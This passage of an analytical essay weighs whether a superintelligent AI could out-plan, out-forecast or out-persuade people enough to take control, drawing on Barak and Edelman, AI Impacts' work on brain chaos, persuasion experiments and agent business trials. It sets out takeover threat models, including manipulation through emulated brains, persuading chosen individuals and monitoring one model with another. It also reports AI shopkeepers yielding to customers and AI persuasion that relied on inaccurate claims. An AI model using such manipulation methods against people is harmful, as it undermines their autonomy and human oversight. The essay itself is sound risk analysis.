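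Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a planner could take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever one is true. Engineers did this when they prepared GPS satellites to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This works well for one or two uncertainties but gets harder as the number grows.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kelly expects AI to accelerate discovery, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that experiments may limit an AI's speed, but much less than people tend to assume. How much experiments would limit it depends on the field.

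### A proof and an enzyme

Mathematics needs no experiments, so it shows what reasoning can do when missing data are not the problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

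Within a day, volunteers had compiled the proof's code and run several independent checking programs on it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*.

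Some things remained unsettled about the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, though none gives much reason to doubt that it is valid. Maier noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no written paper, only code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge admits in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he hasn't mastered all the surrounding mathematics, and what is known about Claude's share of the work rests on his account.

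Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) had made a claim about biology that was much harder to check. It said that Claude had found the system with only general direction from the company's scientists. About 950 AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that viruses that infect bacteria had a row of repeating DNA segments, similar to those in CRISPR, next to the gene for a known type of enzyme.

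*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters from existing data. The discovery gives some support to the view that people underuse the data they have. But when Anthropic announced it, nobody knew what the newly found biological system did. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing. Finding out what the system does will take laboratory experiments.

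There is also a dispute about how independently Claude made the discovery. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his group had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. It had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used his work. If it did, part of what looked like reasoning from public data would have come from another group's research.

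In Anthropic's next biology project, in November, Claude searched a protein database for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, hollow structures found in animal cells, and helped to choose 44 candidate genes. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that researchers tested these predictions by putting the genes into bacteria. Only 15 gave protein that they could purify, and only seven of those formed structures like vaults. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments. But Claude also helped the team cut the time needed to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, which supports the argument that AI can shorten experiments.

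Other scientists had already suspected that bacteria and their viruses carry such proteins. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), the biochemist Edward Marcotte says that the real advance was confirming in the laboratory that the particles form. Independent experts had not yet reviewed the study.

### Plans with many untested steps

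Testing many genes at once was a sensible way to deal with uncertain predictions. If each of the 44 had an independent one-in-six chance of forming vaults, at least one was more than 99.9% likely to do so. But a plan that relied on a single gene, with no second try, would have failed about five times in six. (Claude's best guess might have done better than its average one.)

Now suppose that a plan has 20 untested steps, and that each has a 95% chance of working if all the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole plan works is

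$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A plan whose steps each look nearly certain will probably fail if it has enough of them. If each step has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, a 50-step plan has about an 8% chance of success. For a 20-step plan to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

Better reasoning can improve these odds a great deal. If the planner can settle 12 of the 20 steps from what people already know, the other eight all succeed about 66% of the time. If it can make every step 99% reliable, the whole plan works about 82% of the time. But small misjudgements also compound. If the steps that look 95% reliable are really 90% reliable, the plan works about 12% of the time, the same as Laplace's chain of twenty witnesses.

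Some very long plans work the first time. NASA counted 344 single points of failure on the James Webb Space Telescope, any of which could have ruined the mission, and the telescope still unfolded successfully after its launch in 2021. If each had been 95% reliable, the chance of success would have been about one in 46 million. A 90% chance of success required an average reliability of about 99.97%. Engineers achieved this by testing the parts on the ground for years.

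An AI that wanted similar reliability for a new technology would need laboratories, materials and time, unless existing data were already sufficient. It could start with less certainty if it could correct the plan as it went along. The AI in the tone-of-voice story can neither run experiments nor correct its plan. The people who eventually build the nanofactories would presumably run their own tests and fix their own mistakes, but they would be pursuing their own goals, which might differ from the AI's.

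## Forecasting and strategy over long periods

The head of a company can't test a strategy in a laboratory. If she sells a product at a loss to win customers, she may wait five years to learn whether that was wise, and the market will have changed by then. A superintelligence trying to direct events over years would have the same difficulty. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps least with decisions of this kind.

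They assume that someone will build an AI far better than today's humans in many fields, and they grant that an AI may be able to carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that such an AI would have a decisive edge over people using AI tools that have only short-term goals.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge counts, even though the bridge must stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years or a plan to take over the world doesn't count, because nobody can assess it with confidence until it has been carried out.

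Barak and Edelman think humans could lose control to an AI only if two things are true: someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, and in several important fields, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. The second condition matters because a hostile AI would face future humans with powerful tools of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

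They doubt the second condition mainly because forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. A sophisticated forecaster is much more accurate than a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but over long ones both have about the same error. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are too hard for simple rules but not impossible to answer.

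A toy model shows the pattern. Suppose that the correlation between a person's forecasts and what actually happens is $e^{-t}$ for events $t$ years away, and that an AI's forecasts lose accuracy half as fast. The AI's lead is then

$$e^{-t/2} - e^{-t}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the AI's lead is about 0.01 for events a week away, peaks at 0.25 for events about 17 months away, and is below 0.01 again at ten years. If both forecasters could see ten times as far ahead, the lead would peak at about 14 years. We can't tell from Barak and Edelman's argument where the peak falls in business or politics.

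In Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, the AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains its suggestions in terms of something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human would decide whether to do so. The AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy that has no visible intermediate progress and no short explanation, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly, and would benefit only by sticking with it. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

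It is odd to judge an AI chief executive by whether it could follow an inexplicable ten-year plan, since human executives don't follow such plans either. Most of them pick a direction, watch the results and adjust, and an AI could do that too. Barak and Edelman say they can't rule out an AI with superhuman "gut feeling", though they saw nothing in deep learning to support the idea.

The AI adviser may also gradually start making the decisions, with the human still formally approving them. If its suggestions nearly always turn out better than the human's own, a leader who overrules it will lose ground to competitors who don't.

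Barak and Edelman also need people to have short-term tools about as powerful as the long-term planner. They expect this partly because of how training works. If a system receives a reward only after $H$ actions, and each action has a probability $\epsilon$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting any useful signal is

$$(1-\epsilon)^H$$

If each action carries a 5% risk, the chance of getting through 100 actions safely is about 0.6%. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, which they think are unlikely to produce long-term goals. They also hope that people could extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system.

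That hope has weakened. Edelman, posting on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that such extraction would more likely than not be "extremely hard". According to a footnote in the essay, training on short episodes might also accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, so the AI tools people use could have such goals too. Another critic pointed out that some short-term jobs are hard to specify. A program can check whether someone has found a security flaw in software, but no simple test shows that a laboratory's biological defences are foolproof.

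### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman take evidence about people from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used army entrance tests to compare the cognitive scores of Swedish men in various elite occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
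| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders score lower than the experts, although the heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions require less cognitive skill than medium-range ones. They say that if leadership depended mainly on fast information processing, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

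The gaps in scores are too small to support much of this argument. The heads of large firms score only 0.05 standard deviations below lawyers and judges, and 0.35 below doctors. Among company heads, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. This trend counts against the argument, because someone who runs a company of 1,000 people presumably has to plan further ahead, and for more people, than someone who runs a company of 15.

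Leaders also need other qualities. Medical schools choose students largely by academic results, which depend on much the same abilities as the army's test. Voters and company boards care about charm, stamina and connections as well. Suppose that success as a leader depends on intelligence $z$ and on an unrelated bundle of other traits $c$, both measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{success} = w z + \sqrt{1-w^2}\; c$$

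If boards choose the best one person in a thousand, the people they choose will average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in this combined measure, and $3.37w$ in intelligence. The leaders' average of 0.85 in the Swedish data then implies a $w$ of about 0.25. The model matches that average even though it assumes that each extra standard deviation of intelligence adds the same amount to success. The data therefore can't distinguish falling returns from steady ones.

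Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They admit that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible that firms would pay so much for the wrong people. That is a fair reason to think that boards choose sensibly among the available candidates, all of whom are human and few of whom excel at everything. But we can infer little from it about the value of a candidate far outside the human range.

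### Lower returns and a single winning strategy

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, think the argument points to something interesting, but that its measure of distance should reflect how chaotic or complex a system is, as well as how far ahead someone is looking. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century away more easily than anyone can predict a pinball's next dozen bounces. They also deny that the best possible performance in a chaotic system takes less skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them is difficult. Chaos reduces the benefit of each additional unit of intelligence but doesn't eliminate it.

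They also think people perform far below the best possible level at many tasks, so they doubt that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

A critic in the online discussion of the essay raised another objection to the comparison with chaos, which was that the weather stays within limits while wealth and technology accumulate. A firm that grows by 5% a year will be 78% larger after 30 years than one that started at the same size and grew by 3%, even if neither could forecast recessions. Barak replied that simple rules usually capture the predictable part of the distant future best, because complicated ones are more sensitive to noise.

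The argument about forecasting may be right, but a firm can grow faster through many short-term successes, such as cheaper parts and better designs. People with good short-term tools could also build up this kind of advantage.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected more generally that an AI has to find only one long-term strategy with a significant advantage, while the essay's title implies that none exists. The reader is right about the title, but the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy in advance, which is the hard part when the search space is large. Barak and Edelman say at the outset that their claims are unproven and only more likely than not to be true, and the objection doesn't show that they have the odds wrong.

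### Beating people instead of physics

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think that forecasting has a high irreducible error, which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people already forecast almost as well as this error allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools.

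The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, makes the claim more precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the best probability anyone could give from the available information is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

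$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A better forecaster can reduce only the first term. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Most of the error in this example is unavoidable, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires.

How much error is unavoidable, however, depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster with better sources can tell which of these events have a 95% chance and which have a 20% chance. If two thirds are of the first kind, the average chance is still 70%, but this forecaster's expected score is about 0.085. An AI that could read more documents than any team of analysts might improve its score this way, if the documents contain the missing facts.

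Defenders of the contest claim reply more simply that an AI needs only to beat humans, not to come anywhere near what physics allows. A small lead can be worth a lot. Suppose a betting market prices those events at 60% and an AI correctly estimates the chance at 70%. Its Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's. But if it stakes a quarter of its money on each event, it will typically multiply its money about 8.7 times over 100 independent bets.

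Long-range strategy offers fewer chances to use such a lead. A leader may make only a handful of ten-year decisions in a career, and over three bets of the same kind, the typical gain is only about 7%. The opponents' tools matter even more. If people have a tool that moves the market price to 69%, the AI's typical gain over 100 bets falls to about 2%, even if it adjusts its stakes optimally. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest here, because it depends on people's tools being nearly as good as the AI, not on the AI's forecasts being poor.

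### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares people and language models on questions about future events. Its most accurate human forecasters are superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute adjusted these scores for question difficulty because the people and the newer models had mostly answered different questions.

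The institute's straight-line projection was that the models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and machines to end up close together in forecasting skill, so a tie would be consistent with their view. A model that kept improving well past the superforecasters would refute it.

AI forecasters had mixed results in 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In its second-quarter tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the ten best bots. That summer, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, most of them human.

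All these results are for short-range questions. Nobody can score a five-year forecast by a 2025 model until 2030, and by then the model will be long out of date. Human forecasting records cover longer periods. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner say that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's early research declined towards chance about five years out. This fits Barak and Edelman's picture of human forecasters, but it doesn't show how much further ahead a better forecaster could predict.

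One recent forecast about AI itself looked too low in less than a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction about the longest software tasks that AI could complete about half the time. The record was then about five hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. The forecaster had a trend line going back to 2019 and had already allowed for some acceleration.

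### Machines in charge of a shop

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. Each model started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844.

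In its worst run, the same model fell well below this average and finished with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs in which it broke down, often after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. Some models then stopped trying to sell anything. The researchers found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up, so lack of memory alone doesn't seem to explain them.

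Anthropic tried something similar with a real shop in its San Francisco office. In the first trial of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, newer models did better, and Anthropic added another AI as chief executive. The chief executive reduced discounts but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

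Later trials were more ambitious. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes research on AI, AI managers have been left to run a real cafe and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In a project called AI Village, models organise live events. 80,000 Hours describes these odd experiments as the best available attempts to measure how far models fall short on messy real-world work, and says that models still struggle with it.

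These trials test persistence more than foresight. A shopkeeper who sets a bad price finds out within days, so a good one can succeed through feedback control, correcting mistakes as they appear. The early failures came from forgetting orders and giving in to customers, not from chaos. Better models may well overcome these faults, and a year of steady profit would be good evidence for the steering claim. It would be weaker evidence that an AI can choose a strategy whose results take ten years to appear.

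### What task horizons measure

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

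A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. Anthropic estimated in June that the horizon was doubling about every four months. If that continued, models would reach year-long tasks in a little over two years.

But a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research expect the horizon for 90% reliability to be much lower. If a model were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean a 90% horizon of about 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. A real agent can check its work and repair mistakes, so its chance of failure may not be constant. Checking is easier on the "easy-to-verify" tasks in Redwood's title, because a model can run software tests and find a mistake within minutes.

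METR's horizon also measures hours of work, not the time it takes to see a result. An analyst might need an afternoon to recommend that a company enter a new market, and the company might need five years to find out whether she was right. A model could complete year-long programming projects and still be no better than a person at making that recommendation. So the rapid growth in task horizons undermines the idea that AI will be limited to short tasks, but it doesn't test Barak and Edelman's claim that intelligence adds less when results are further off.

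Barak and Edelman's doubts about training look weaker than they did in 2022, when they wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it heavily to train their best models. Much of that training uses programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers quickly, though Barak and Edelman did say that goals of this kind would suit AI best.

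### How Barak's view has moved

Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expected AI to reach roughly human-level general ability within two to four years, and to become superhuman in more and more respects over about the same period. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially and might be starting to speed up.

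He also seems to expect AI to take on the senior jobs that the 2022 essay described as least suited to it. In comments that appear to be his under the September 2025 post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes AI systems moving from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take months, and from being interns to managing other AIs. He extends the analogy to an AI mayor and then an AI ruler of a country. He accepts that deeply integrated AI systems could cause a catastrophe if they all turned malicious at once, but he thinks people would probably see smaller failures first.

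His case for human survival now depends mainly on the balance of power. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, he says, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He accepts that a lone superintelligence that set out to destroy humanity would succeed. But if many people have superintelligent systems, he expects defenders to keep the advantage as long as they control more superintelligence than attackers do.

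Barak still argues, as he did in 2022, that people survive because they have AI on their side, but he no longer relies on a limit to what long-term planning can achieve. His argument now depends on the defenders' AI systems being trustworthy. Barak says developers can use one copy of a model to monitor another because current models mostly do the task they are given and don't conspire. He would start to worry if models showed "persistent long term goals" that stayed the same whatever job they were doing.

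He hasn't become more confident about the distant future. He advises safety researchers to choose work with measurable benefits within a few years, because what happens after that is "extremely uncertain".

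## Predicting and persuading people

Most plans that take years depend at some point on someone's decision. An engineer must approve a design, a voter must turn out, or, in the tone-of-voice story, a listener must speak a little differently to the next person they meet. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, they argue, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person.

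### Chaos in nerve cells

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for chaos in nervous systems, the best of which comes from small pieces of tissue. A nerve cell fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. A standard model of a squid's giant nerve fibre can settle down, fire rhythmically or behave chaotically. Real fibres have behaved similarly in the laboratory, though some of the experiments used very unnatural stimulation. In a network of cells from guinea pigs' brains, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

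It is harder to tell whether a whole brain is chaotic. Electrodes on the head pick up the combined activity of millions of cells, and researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals from a healthy brain are chaos or noise. Recordings during an epileptic seizure are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. But brain activity is unusually simple during a seizure, and The Transmitter's *is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes a brain that isn't seizing as vastly harder to model.

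AI Impacts concludes that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. If errors in the copy doubled every half second, as they can in a seizure, they would double 1,680 times during a 14-minute conversation. Predicting the end of the conversation from its beginning would then require data accurate to about 500 decimal places.

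This would be a problem for one imagined method of manipulation, in which a superintelligence emulates someone's brain, tries many remarks on the emulation, and then says whatever worked best to the real person. AI Impacts argues that this kind of persuasion is impossible if nobody can emulate a brain accurately. Emulation is also hard for more ordinary reasons. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have known how they connect since 1986. Yet in 2023 AI Impacts reported that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm, apparently in part because of a lack of funding.

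### From nerve cells to behaviour

Differences in neural activity don't always lead to differences in behaviour. A minute after two emulations of the same person start running, their neurons may be firing at quite different times, but both will probably give the same answer when asked their mother's name.

AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, even long in advance, and gives several reasons. The parts of the brain that matter for a particular behaviour may not be chaotic. Even if they are chaotic, the statistics of the behaviour may be predictable, as long as those statistics don't drift. People also have brains much like the brains of the people they are predicting, so imagining themselves in someone's place may work better than using a model with a very different structure. An AI might not have that advantage.

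In computer simulations of a small piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, activity is chaotic but can still be partly reliable. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, started runs from identical states and found that any noise or slight disturbance made them diverge chaotically. Sensory signals could overcome this and make cells fire at reliable times, though considerable variation remained. In a simulation described in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, signals recorded while an apparatus moved an animal's whisker made the cells more reliable, but the correlation between repeated runs still only ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4.

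A network's computation can be much steadier than the timing of its cells' firing. In the model network of *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a little noise noticeably changed when cells fired but made virtually no difference to how accurately the network reconstructed its input. Thirty times as much noise increased the errors only modestly. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from real cells in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. The cells' responses to touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. However, these cells handle incoming touch signals and may be more predictable than those involved in a decision.

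There is also evidence that single cells can affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents noticed when researchers stimulated one neuron in the cortex. But the researchers made that neuron fire in a rapid burst, a far larger disturbance than the atomic-scale uncertainty in AI Impacts' argument.

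Chaos probably matters most when a decision is close. Tiny differences in a brain might determine which of two similar soups someone orders in a restaurant, but they are unlikely to change whether that person leaves if the building catches fire.

An emulation could also be useful after it had diverged from the original. A superintelligence could run it many times to estimate probabilities, as weather centres do with their forecasts. Suppose it tested two remarks in 1,000 runs each, and the emulation agreed to a request 900 times after the first and 300 times after the second. The superintelligence would know which remark to use, even if no run matched what the person went on to think. So it might improve its odds of persuading someone even if chaos prevented it from scripting the conversation in advance. AI Impacts isn't sure this method could work, because the probabilities might drift.

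### Influence without simulation

AI Impacts suspects that rules of thumb predict people's behavior more than a second ahead better than a detailed brain model would, much as long-run averages eventually beat weather models. It infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. A reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson on LessWrong drew the opposite conclusion, because many ordinary people are already very good at manipulating others. They evidently do it without simulating anyone's neurons. Another reader agreed that chaos would make it impossible to predict a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but called that "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

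Rules of thumb work because groups are more predictable than their members. Suppose a message gives each of 10,000 people an independent 20% chance of donating to a charity. The number of donors will be between 1,900 and 2,100 about 99% of the time, although the sender can't predict whether any particular recipient will donate.

An AI needs only regularities like these to shift the average opinion of many people. To get one particular person to do something now, it needs a good chance of succeeding with that person. To determine what that person does months later, it also needs its influence to last through everything that happens to them in the meantime.

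### AI against debaters and canvassers

The average effect is the easiest to measure. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations in total. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026.

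In the first three, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

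| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

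The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying more information, and there was no sign that it understood its listeners unusually well. This supports the reply to Heninger and Johnson, because the AI outdid experts at persuasion without emulating the people it persuaded.

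It may also mean that the lead can't grow much further through longer messages. At 294 words a message, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which would take most adults around eight minutes to read. A 14-minute conversation leaves little time to read more. To extend the lead, a more capable AI would have to choose its words better, and these experiments don't show how much that would help.

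For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking to one of them or to an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

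These were written conversations between strangers who had agreed to take part. The researchers note that the results may not extend to face-to-face meetings or to persuaders their listeners already know and trust.

### How much personal tailoring adds

An AI's ability to persuade someone seems to depend little on detailed knowledge of that person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of a study of 76,977 people. Some models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some of the training methods added nine facts such as age and party affiliation. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, while conversations with the most advanced models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points.

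Other results are mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 out-persuaded a human in about two thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the listener. Because the experiment compared an AI using tailored messages with a person, it doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies have found little advantage for tailored messages over strong generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals aimed at the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

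These experiments don't establish an upper limit on how persuasive an AI could be. A dozen facts about someone is very little compared with years of their messages, which a superintelligence might be able to read. Even without a profile, an AI learns about the other person from their replies. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that gain may come from the AI's ability to respond to each objection, but a conversation also contains more material than a short message.

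### Getting one person to act

Changing what people think is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

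These are large effects for a short chat, but they are averages across groups. If the AI put nobody off signing, a rise of 19.7 points means it changed the decision of about one person in five. The other four would have made the same decision after a conversation about recycling. For someone with a 30% chance of signing, the same rise would make it about 50%. That would help a campaign, but a plan that needs one particular person to sign couldn't rely on it.

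A plan that needs help from any one of several people is more likely to get it. If each of 20 people independently has a 20% chance of agreeing to a request, at least one will agree about 99% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of reporting the request, at least one will report it about 64% of the time.

The petition experiments also give a reason not to infer actions from opinions. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did, so the AI was often getting people to do something they already favoured. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Signing a petition one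 supports and giving away part of a £1 bonus are both poor tests of that prediction.

The evidence shows that an AI can make a person more likely to do something easy that they have little reason to refuse, but not that it can rely on a chosen individual to make a sacrifice or do something dangerous or abhorrent.

### What remains months later

Some effects last for a couple of weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that an AI conversation made people more intellectually humble, with an effect just as large 14 days later among 400 participants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that lasted about as long, though only 47 people completed the follow-up.

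Political opinions have been easier to track over long periods. In the 2025 study of 76,977 people, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers who had compared AI with debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

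The decline seems to slow. If an effect kept only 40% of its strength each month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the AI's effect still had about 15%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and topics. Still, a small average change of opinion can evidently last most of a year.

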